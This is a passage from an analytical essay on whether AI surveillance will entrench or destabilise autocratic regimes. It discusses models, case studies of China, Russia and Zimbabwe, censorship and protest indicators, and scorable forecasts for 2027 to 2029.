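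| Level of technology | Both sides benefit | Only the opposition benefits | Only the government benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 16% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 22% | 44% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 22% | 11% |
| 4 | 1% | 16% | 4% |

When AI helps both the government and its opponents, the danger to the government rises and then falls almost to zero as the technology improves, so optimists and pessimists could both be right at different stages. Even technology that helps only the opposition eventually makes the government safer, because the government responds with more repression. When the technology is at its most advanced, the government is less likely to fall if its opponents have it too. The government would still rather keep it from them, because the harm to it from the extra repression slightly outweighs the benefit of the added safety.

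The model assumes that more effort always stops more opponents, and it has no false alarms, lying officials or disloyal generals. It therefore leaves out most of what the brittleness view is about and fits a government that already knows how to use its tools. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Dragu and Lupu, 2022) gives Egypt as an example. Hosni Mubarak's government was poor at digital surveillance, but Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government learned from its fall, and Egypt had no comparable protest movement in the following decade.

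### Whether the ruler fears crowds or colleagues

Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that a ruler can't build a security service that gives the best protection against both coups and uprisings. To prevent a coup, he divides the work among rival agencies and recruits from a narrow group he trusts. To prevent an uprising, he needs a single agency with agents from every part of society, who know their neighbors and can pick out the few people who matter.

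Greitens finds that divided security services gather worse intelligence than coordinated ones and give their agents reasons to use more violence. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had several overlapping agencies with no authority coordinating them, and one internal security officer for every 5,090 people. Taiwan under its dictatorship had a coordinated service and one officer for every 132 people.

AI surveillance works best when one agency can combine everyone's records, but a ruler who fears a coup has good reason to prevent that. He may get much less from the same cameras than a ruler who fears protests. However, *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compared six AI systems in different countries, found that systems divided among agencies could also support authoritarian practices, because nobody was clearly accountable for them.

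AI might also make the ruler's choice easier. Cebul and Pinckney (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, argue that early arrests let a government avoid the public violence that makes soldiers change sides. In Belarus in 2020, for example, some police officers took off their uniforms in public after being ordered to use force on peaceful protesters. A government that stops the crowd from forming does not have to test whether its police would obey. This helps only until a crowd forms. The ruler then faces the guardianship dilemma with forces he has never tested.

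### What happens when the ruler cuts the network

Anita Gohdes studied how the Syrian government's violence varied with internet access during the civil war. Her early results, presented in a talk (Gohdes 2014), showed that in provinces with full access, about one in four government killings targeted particular people, compared with fewer than one in ten in those with none. Internet access helps opponents organize, but it also helps the government find them. A shutdown hides both protests and crackdowns, and cuts off a source of information for the government.

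The Syrian government may have cut access where it was already planning heavy attacks, so the pattern doesn't prove that shutdowns caused the indiscriminate killing. But it is still evidence of a serious problem for AI surveillance, which needs a steady supply of data. In a crisis, a ruler may have to choose between monitoring his opponents and cutting off their access. If he cuts it off, his forces are more likely to hit the wrong people, which risks the backlash described earlier.

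### When the state no longer needs workers

The newest model that deals with AI is by Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*. They imagine a state that acts for the owners of machines and other capital. Workers decide whether to revolt, and they are more tempted when capital takes a larger share of income. If the state does nothing about the danger, its chance of surviving is

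(1 / β) × (labor's share of income / capital's share),

where β measures how rewarding a successful revolt would be. If β is 3 and workers receive 60% of income, the state has a 50% chance of surviving. If automation cuts their share to 40%, its chance falls to 22%.

The state can limit automation, share the gains or repress. Sharing the gains costs more as automation spreads, because discontent grows. Repression costs a fixed share of output, because the state needs an army and police whether discontent is mild or severe. Once automation spreads far enough, repression is therefore cheaper than sharing, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. This result still holds when technology also creates new jobs for people. Acemoglu and his coauthors add that AI surveillance would strengthen the result by making repression cheaper.

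The model's state is less vulnerable to backlash than real ones are, because repression always reduces the risk of revolt to the same low level. The model also leaves out the leverage that citizens get from strikes and taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a state that gets less revenue from its citizens loses less by taking away their power. Veitch expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure by leaving them with more citizens who are both unnecessary and angry. Both effects are plausible, but the anger may come first if office jobs disappear before robots can replace the police.

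### Buying surveillance from abroad

Most autocracies can't build advanced surveillance systems but can buy them. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) cites research by Britain's Institute of Development Studies that found 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese systems that recognize faces and track cars, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Chinese banks lend some of the money, according to Nyabiage in the South China Morning Post.

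A typical purchase is 2,000 to 5,000 cameras. One of the researchers told ADF Magazine that his team had not seen any of the 11 countries try to measure whether the systems worked. The spending therefore shows what governments want, but not how much control they have gained.

Imported systems can also give the supplier power over the buyer. In September 2025 a leak exposed more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship systems resembling China's Great Firewall. InterSecLab, a research group, found that Geedge's customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Employees in China manage the systems remotely, and the company shares data about internet users in customer countries with students at a Chinese government laboratory, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

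The arrangement greatly helps a poor government. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* explains that customers don't need many skilled engineers of their own because software updates can give them features first tested in China. But a supplier with remote access could presumably disable the system or spy on the ruler who bought it.

Losing one supplier may not matter much if another is available. When the Canadian company Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 under US sanctions, the Chinese company Geedge took over. Geedge reportedly reused some of Sandvine's equipment, according to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. This suggests that Western sanctions alone won't disable such systems. Switching suppliers also leaves buyers more dependent on Chinese companies, and China's government has little reason to cut off a friendly dictator.

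### Six conditions

These theories and cases suggest six conditions that a forecaster could check.

| Condition | Favors entrenchment | Favors collapse | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative capacity | Officials act on what the AI finds | Officials ignore alerts or falsify data | Moderate for preventing protests, weak for regime survival |
| Main danger to the ruler | Crowds | Insiders | Good historical cases, but few involve AI |
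| Need for citizens' labor and taxes | Low, with reliable enforcers | High, or jobs disappear before enforcers are reliable | Mostly theory |
| Source of the AI | Home-made, or several willing suppliers | One foreign supplier that could withdraw | Good on who buys what, almost none on survival |
| Opposition's tools | Much worse than the government's | Good enough to organize before police react | Theory, with mixed results from older technology |
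| Shocks | Rare | Frequent | Strong that they endanger regimes, weak on whether AI changes this |

Administrative capacity is probably the condition with the best evidence of a direct link to technology, because protests fell in Chinese cities that monitored their grid workers. The economic model in *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) gives a compatible result. In the model, harsh autocracy and fast AI progress can coexist if surveillance extracts data effectively, but otherwise harsher rule goes with declining AI and lower output.

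The effect of the opposition's tools is the hardest to predict. Dragu and Lupu's table shows that better tools for opponents can make a government safer. But Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, point out that in a very repressive regime the opposition is also unsure how popular the ruler is. An AI tool that gave opponents even a rough estimate could remove one of their main reasons for not protesting.

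### China, Russia and Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe is among the 11 African countries that bought Chinese surveillance systems. The ratings below are judgments, and specialists could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Condition | China | Russia | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative capacity | High | High in Moscow, uneven elsewhere | Low |
| Main danger | Both crowds and insiders | Insiders | Insiders |
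| Need for citizens | High | Lower for taxes, high for soldiers | Low for taxes |
| Source of the AI | Home | Mostly home, with foreign chips | Abroad |
| Opposition's tools | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Shocks | Rare | Frequent | Frequent |

The case for entrenchment is strongest in China, which has the officials to act on what its AI finds and no foreign supplier that can switch the system off. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that AI could also help Xi Jinping beyond surveillance, because a new AI elite whose success depends on him could become an alternative base of support and make him less dependent on established officials. Kaire stresses that nobody knows how far this has gone. But China's economy still needs hundreds of millions of workers, and its government can give all of them the same grievance at once, as it did with zero-COVID.

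Russia has good tools for controlling crowds, including facial recognition in Moscow's subway, and it restricted Facebook and Twitter early in its full-scale war in Ukraine. But its most dangerous recent challenge came from armed insiders, against whom subway cameras were of no use. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries took over a military headquarters in Rostov and drove toward Moscow, stopping only after a negotiated deal. The war also makes shocks more likely and increases the state's need for soldiers.

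Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in November 2017, though his party stayed in power. Five months later the new government reportedly signed a facial recognition deal with the Chinese company CloudWalk (Feldstein 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*). Such a system could help find protesters, but it offers a president little protection from the generals who put him in office. The survey of Zimbabweans described earlier suggests that crackdowns may also backfire there. Of the three, Zimbabwe is the least likely to become entrenched through AI, but it isn't necessarily the most likely to fall, because its ruling party had already survived decades of economic crisis without AI.

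### When the conditions conflict

Each condition affects only some of the ways a regime can lose power, so adding the conditions up would be a mistake. It is better to start with the yearly rate at which similar regimes lose power, split that rate by cause, and apply each condition only to the causes it affects.

Suppose a regime has a 4% chance of falling each year, with the causes in the same proportions as in the postwar record. Coups account for about 1.4 percentage points, uprisings for 0.7 and everything else for 1.9. The ruler merges his security agencies so that one AI system can use all their data. If this halves the risk from uprisings but raises the risk of a coup by half, his total risk rises to about 4.4%. Even a one-quarter increase in the coup risk would cancel the benefit. For a ruler whose main danger is an uprising, the same merger could lower the total risk considerably.

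The adjustments should also be small, because the evidence is thin and the conditions overlap. A state with capable officials is also more likely to build its own AI, so counting both in full would largely double-count one advantage. If a forecaster multiplied a 3% annual rate by 1.25 for each of six conditions, the result would be 11%, far higher than the evidence justifies. A sensible limit might be to halve or double the starting rate. A regime that starts at 3% a year would then have a 14% to 46% chance of falling within ten years, compared with 26% with no adjustment. That range is wide, but it excludes near-certain survival or collapse.

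### Explaining any outcome afterwards

Six conditions that can each favor either entrenchment or collapse have 64 possible combinations. In 62 of them the conditions are split, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a condition that explains it.

The theories are also hard to test. Dragu and Lupu note that different versions of their model match the conflicting results of earlier research on dissent and repression, and they suggest that technology may be the factor missing from that research. They may be right, but a model that fits every result gains little support from any of them until researchers measure the technology separately. Outcomes can be hard to interpret too. Baker and colleagues point out that coup attempts have become rarer while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable, which could reflect stronger regimes, weaker motives or changes in what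 plotters know.

Adding conditions after a surprise also makes the list harder to test. In January 2026 a US raid removed Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's ruler, and none of the six conditions deals directly with a hostile great power. Adding a seventh would make the list fit Venezuela, but it would also double the number of combinations to 128. Kaire cites a count of 92 autocracies in the world, so there would be more combinations than regimes to test them on.

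A forecaster should therefore write down the conditions, each country's ratings and the size of every adjustment before the outcome is known. Someone who doesn't know the forecasts should then decide which regimes have fallen. At 3% a year, about 24 of the 92 autocracies would fall within ten years. The conditions would have added nothing if the adjusted forecasts predicted those falls no better than the starting rates for each type of regime.

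## What to watch, and what each side should predict

Counting which regimes fall would be the most direct test of the two views, but it won't settle the dispute soon because regimes fall too rarely. Suppose AI halves the chance that an autocracy falls in a given year. Researchers compare autocracies that rely heavily on AI with autocracies that don't. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they accept a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. If d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of breakdowns in the two groups, they need

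1/d₁ + 1/d₂ = (ln 2)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 0.061.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and ln 2 is the size of a halving on a logarithmic scale. If the groups are the same size, the ordinary regimes will have twice as many breakdowns, so the researchers need about 49 there and 24 in the AI-heavy group, or 73 in total. With 40 ordinary autocracies falling at 4% a year, 40 AI-heavy ones falling at 2%, and a new autocracy replacing each one that falls, there would be 2.4 breakdowns a year. At that rate the study would take about 30 years, and after three years it would have only a one-in-seven chance of detecting the effect.

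Smaller effects would take far longer to detect. Stopping every postwar uprising would have cut the annual breakdown rate from 4.9% to 4.0%. Detecting a cut of that size would take about 770 breakdowns, more than three times as many as the world had between 1946 and 2010.

Waiting also wouldn't solve the problem that governments don't adopt AI at random. Governments that expect unrest have more reason to buy it, which could make AI look useless or even harmful. Rich and well-organized governments can afford more of it, which could make it look effective when their success comes from their money and officials.

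### Facial recognition and protest in Chinese cities

The most careful attempt to get around this problem is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition. A rise of one standard deviation in a city's unrest led its police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more the next quarter. A simple comparison of cities with more and less AI would therefore have been misleading.

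They used the weather instead. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people gather, but police purchases don't affect the weather. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, since a clear day makes no difference in a city where nobody wants to protest. So they combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day, and let an algorithm choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then asked whether favorable conditions produced less unrest in cities whose police already had more AI:

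unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × conditions + β₃ × (AI × conditions) + other factors.

In a city with an average amount of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in conditions favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a city with one standard deviation more police AI, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

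The amount of AI in each city still wasn't random, so Beraja and colleagues looked for other explanations. Cities whose hospitals, schools and public banks had bought AI showed no comparable effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because modern or well-run cities have less unrest. Past unrest didn't explain the result either, and allowing for police hiring barely changed it.

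This is good evidence that police AI reduces local unrest, but weak evidence about whether it helps a regime survive. The same regime ruled every city throughout the study, so the data include no regime breakdowns. Many of the events were minor, including threats to boycott. People whose decision to protest depends on the weather are also probably less determined than those who threaten a government. The data end before the protests of November 2022, so they mostly cover years in which an entrenched regime and a brittle one look the same. The paper concludes in its abstract that AI "entrenches the regime", but notes in a footnote that it does not credit AI with most of China's political stability.

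The study also suggests that repression helped AI development, at least in facial recognition, by creating demand from the police. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including software for private customers.

### An indicator for each crux

Since breakdowns are so rare, forecasters need indicators that change sooner. The table gives one for each of the main cruxes.

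| Crux and indicator | Source | Entrenchment predicts | Brittleness predicts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship in sudden crises: share of banned posts still up after six hours | Archives that save posts every hour | A small and shrinking share | A large share, especially of new slogans | Outsiders hear most about the protests that censors failed to hide |
| Knowledge of silent opponents: protests prevented, as against protests merely punished | Protest databases, court records, leaked police files | Fewer protests start, even in bad years | Long quiet, then large protests that police punish afterward | Censorship hides protests from the count |
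| False alarms: human security staff and budgets | Hiring notices, contracts, published budgets | Fewer staff for the same control | More staff to check alerts | Governments can shift the work to contractors or neighborhood committees |
| Need for human enforcers: units able to use force without human consent | Police tenders, video footage, international inquiries | More of them, including in capitals | Few, because rulers can't trust them | Most police drones only watch |
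| Insider threats: elite purges and plots | Official notices, vacant posts | Few plots, caught early | Repeated purges of the ruler's own appointees | A purge can show either control or fear |
| What the ruler knows: abrupt reversals of national policy | Dated announcements, protest databases | Small, early corrections | Long rigidity, then sudden retreat | A reversal can also show flexibility |
| Need for open information: capability gap of censored models | Tests with private questions | A steady or shrinking gap | A growing gap | Chip shortages cause a gap too |

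None of these indicators directly measures whether a government survives. A government could fail at censorship every time and still defeat protesters in the street, as Iran's did in January 2026.

### When the protest count falls

China's recent protest figures show how an indicator can mislead. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) recorded 846 protests from April to June 2026, 45% fewer than in the same months of 2025. In February, the internet regulator had told platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. The drop in recorded protests may therefore partly reflect censorship, though someone who believed in entrenchment might take it as evidence that surveillance was working.

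If the share of protests that researchers could find also fell by half, a 45% drop in the count would mean that real protests had risen by 10%. But several people often post about the same protest, so losing half the posts should hide fewer than half the protests, and the real number may have fallen somewhat. The figures can't show whether it rose or fell. *中國「異見」遍地開花* (吳, 2026) reports a count of 948 for July to September, still a third below the year before.

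Measuring censorship separately is one way to correct the count. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests in the second half of 2025 and found that two-thirds had disappeared. Repeating the check every year would help show how much of a fall in the count comes from deletion. Posts that showed police detaining or beating protesters were among the most likely to disappear, so the database probably understates how often police punish protesters.

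This matters for comparing prevention with punishment. Police or others used some form of repression in 48% of small-business protests after the start of 2025, up from 39% before. With only 358 such protests, a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. Even if the increase is real, it could mean either that police are failing to prevent protests or that they have become less tolerant of them.

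The database may not last. The Strategist describes it as the last public record of grassroots protest in China, and a small team in Taipei maintains it by collecting posts before censors delete them. Anyone who plans to use it to settle a bet in 2030 should name a second source now.

### Crowds that grow after the police arrive

The timing of arrests may be more informative than the number of protests. In June 2026, people in Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man whom activists accused of killing cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day, which drew more people, and the protest lasted four days before a crackdown ended it. In August 2025, hundreds of people in Jiangyou, Sichuan, protested over the authorities' weak response to the bullying of a teenage girl. After police cracked down, thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy".

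Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests of this kind since 2024, each starting with harm to a person or, in Chongqing, to animals. Nobody could have found the organizers in advance by searching for political opponents, because the cause hadn't existed a few days earlier. These protests therefore fit the brittleness view's account of how unrest starts. But local police ended them within days, and none spread across the country as the November 2022 protests did. A useful indicator would be the share of such protests that double in size after the first arrests, which should fall if police AI gets better at stopping crowds early.

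More frequent protests against one national policy might also be an early sign of a sudden reversal. Freedom House counted 216 protests against zero-COVID in 2022, and they grew more frequent for several months before peaking in late November. But protests can also increase without forcing Beijing into a sudden retreat. According to 吳, protests over land seizures and forced relocation increased about fivefold from 2023 to 2025 and have occurred in 31 regions, yet no such retreat has followed. These protests arise largely because local governments depend on selling land. If AI makes rulers better informed, we should expect Beijing to change that dependence gradually, before the anger spreads further.

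### Reading purges, staff numbers and drones

Purge counts are hard to interpret, even though they are easy to make. Much of the data comes from official notices, such as the one in June 2026 that China's legislature had removed six generals (Zhang 2026, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*). But notices can come long after the event. The authorities announced the investigation of Zhang Youxia in January and his expulsion in September, so a monthly count could place the same purge in either month or both.

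A purge can also show either control or distrust. The army's own newspaper presented the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli as control, writing that it had eliminated a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). How long Xi Jinping's own appointees last is a better indicator. If he keeps having to remove men he recently promoted, whatever he uses to vet them isn't working well.

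Staff numbers are easier to interpret. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits took desk jobs. That favors entrenchment, since many false alarms should have required more officers. But the finding could mislead if the work moved to neighborhood staff who don't appear in police hiring notices.

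Machines that can use force are harder to count, though tenders can show what a government is buying. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) describes a report by the group Tibet Watch, which used police tenders and purchasing records to find fleets of drones across Tibet. The police use them for "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. A ruler still needs human officers if drones only film crowds for them, so the number to watch is how many armed machines could still fire if all their operators refused.

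### Updating on one censorship failure

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how much a single indicator should change her mind. Suppose she will count the next Chinese protest of more than 1,000 people as a censorship failure if most of the posts that censors eventually delete are still up six hours after the protest begins.

She considers three possibilities and not only two, because AI might make little difference to how long regimes last. Before the protest, she gives entrenchment and brittleness 30% each and "little difference" 40%. She thinks censors would fail 20% of the time if entrenchment is right and 60% if brittleness is right. If AI makes little difference, she expects them to fail about half the time. Bayes' rule is

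P(view given failure) = P(view) × P(failure given view) / P(failure).

The overall chance that the censors fail is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44. If they fail, the probability of entrenchment drops to 0.06 / 0.44, or about 14%.

| View | Before | Chance that censors fail | After a failure | After a failure, allowing for what outsiders hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | 30% | 20% | 14% | 19% |
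| Brittleness | 30% | 60% | 41% | 36% |
| Little difference | 40% | 50% | 45% | 45% |

The censors' failure is strong evidence against entrenchment, but it hardly helps in choosing between brittleness and "little difference", because censors without good AI would often fail too. Supporting the brittleness view would require evidence that AI made the failure worse.

The last column corrects for the fact that outsiders are much more likely to learn about a protest when censorship fails. Freedom House reported one such failure in an email to supporters, writing that posts about the Jiangyou protest had outpaced the censors' ability to delete them. Suppose outsiders hear about 90% of protests where censorship fails and 30% of those where it succeeds. Then 43% of the protests they hear about will involve a failure even if entrenchment is right, compared with 82% if brittleness is right and 75%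 if AI makes little difference. News of a failure then lowers the probability of entrenchment only to 19%.

The 20% figure is the most disputable. An entrenched ruler may not need fast censors if his police can clear protesters from the square, and someone who believes that should put the figure much higher. If it were 50%, a failure would barely count as evidence against entrenchment.

### Five forecasts for the end of 2029

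The survival of China's Communist Party would be a poor test, because its chance of still ruling at the end of 2029 is 91% if its yearly risk of losing power is 3%, and 97% if that risk is 1%.

The forecasts below cover January 2027 to December 2029, so anyone could score them in 2030. The percentages are what a firm believer in each view might reasonably give.

| Forecast | Entrenchment | Brittleness |
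|---|---|---|
| At least one AI-heavy autocracy falls in a shock year | 9% | 92% |
| In at least three of the first five Chinese protests with more than 1,000 people, most banned posts are still up after six hours | 6% | 68% |
| Police hiring in the Chinese cities that bought the most surveillance AI falls at least 20% further than in those that bought the least | 55% | 25% |
| China announces an investigation of a general who joined the Central Military Commission at or just after the 2027 party congress | 30% | 65% |
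| A UN inquiry confirms that an autocracy's machines fired on unarmed protesters without a person approving the shots | 15% | 3% |

The forecast about shock years needs the most preparation. Before January 2027, someone has to rank the world's 92 or so autocracies by how much surveillance AI they use and publish the top third, about 31 regimes. Someone also has to define a shock, for example as a 5% fall in national income, a lost war or the ruler's death in office. If one year in ten brings a shock, these regimes will have about nine shock years between them by the end of 2029. The brittle regime described at the start had a 25% chance of falling in such a year, and the entrenched one 1%. Over nine shock years, the chance that at least one regime falls is therefore 92% if they are all brittle and 9% if they are all entrenched.

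This is a much faster test than counting breakdowns in all years, but only for the extreme version of each view. If ordinary regimes have an 8% chance of falling in a shock year, there is a 53% chance that at least one of them falls. A single collapse would count against the entrenchment view, but it wouldn't show that AI had made the regime brittle. The shocks may also be related, since one world recession could hit a dozen of these regimes at once. Forecasters should then count the results as fewer than a dozen separate tests.

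The censorship percentages follow from the Bayesian example. If censorship has a 20% chance of failing at each protest, the chance of at least three failures in five protests is 6%. If the chance of failure is 60%, it is 68%. Whoever scores this forecast should compile the list of protests from news reports and witnesses as well as social media, to reduce the bias toward protests that censors failed to hide.

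The percentages for the generals are rougher. The recent purges show that generals on the commission aren't secure in their jobs. But Xi will choose the next group with years of purges and a great deal of information to guide him. An investigation of one of those new generals within about two years would suggest that he still can't tell whom to trust.

Forecasters could compare the two sides with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If no AI-heavy autocracy falls in a shock year, the brittleness forecast of 92% scores 0.85 and the entrenchment forecast of 9% scores 0.01.

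The strongest evidence against the entrenchment view would be two or more AI-heavy regimes falling in shock years. Under that view's own estimates, the chance of this is about 1 in 300. The evidence would be especially damaging if the rulers had cameras, data and loyal officials and were still caught by surprise. Repeated censorship failures would also count against the view, but less, because a regime can survive them.

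The strongest evidence against the brittleness view would be nine or more shock years with no collapse, which has about an 8% chance if the view is right. Falling police numbers in the cities with the most AI would add to that evidence if protests there stayed rare in a recession. If only three shock years occurred, the chance of no collapse would be 42% even if the view is right, so the test would have to run longer.

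A confirmed case of machines firing on protesters without human approval would weaken the brittleness view in a different way. It would show that at least one ruler had begun to rely less on finding silent opponents and getting accurate news, though not that AI can help with either. If no such case appears by the end of 2029, people who expected automated repression within three years will have been wrong. Amodei set no firm date, so this wouldn't prove him wrong.
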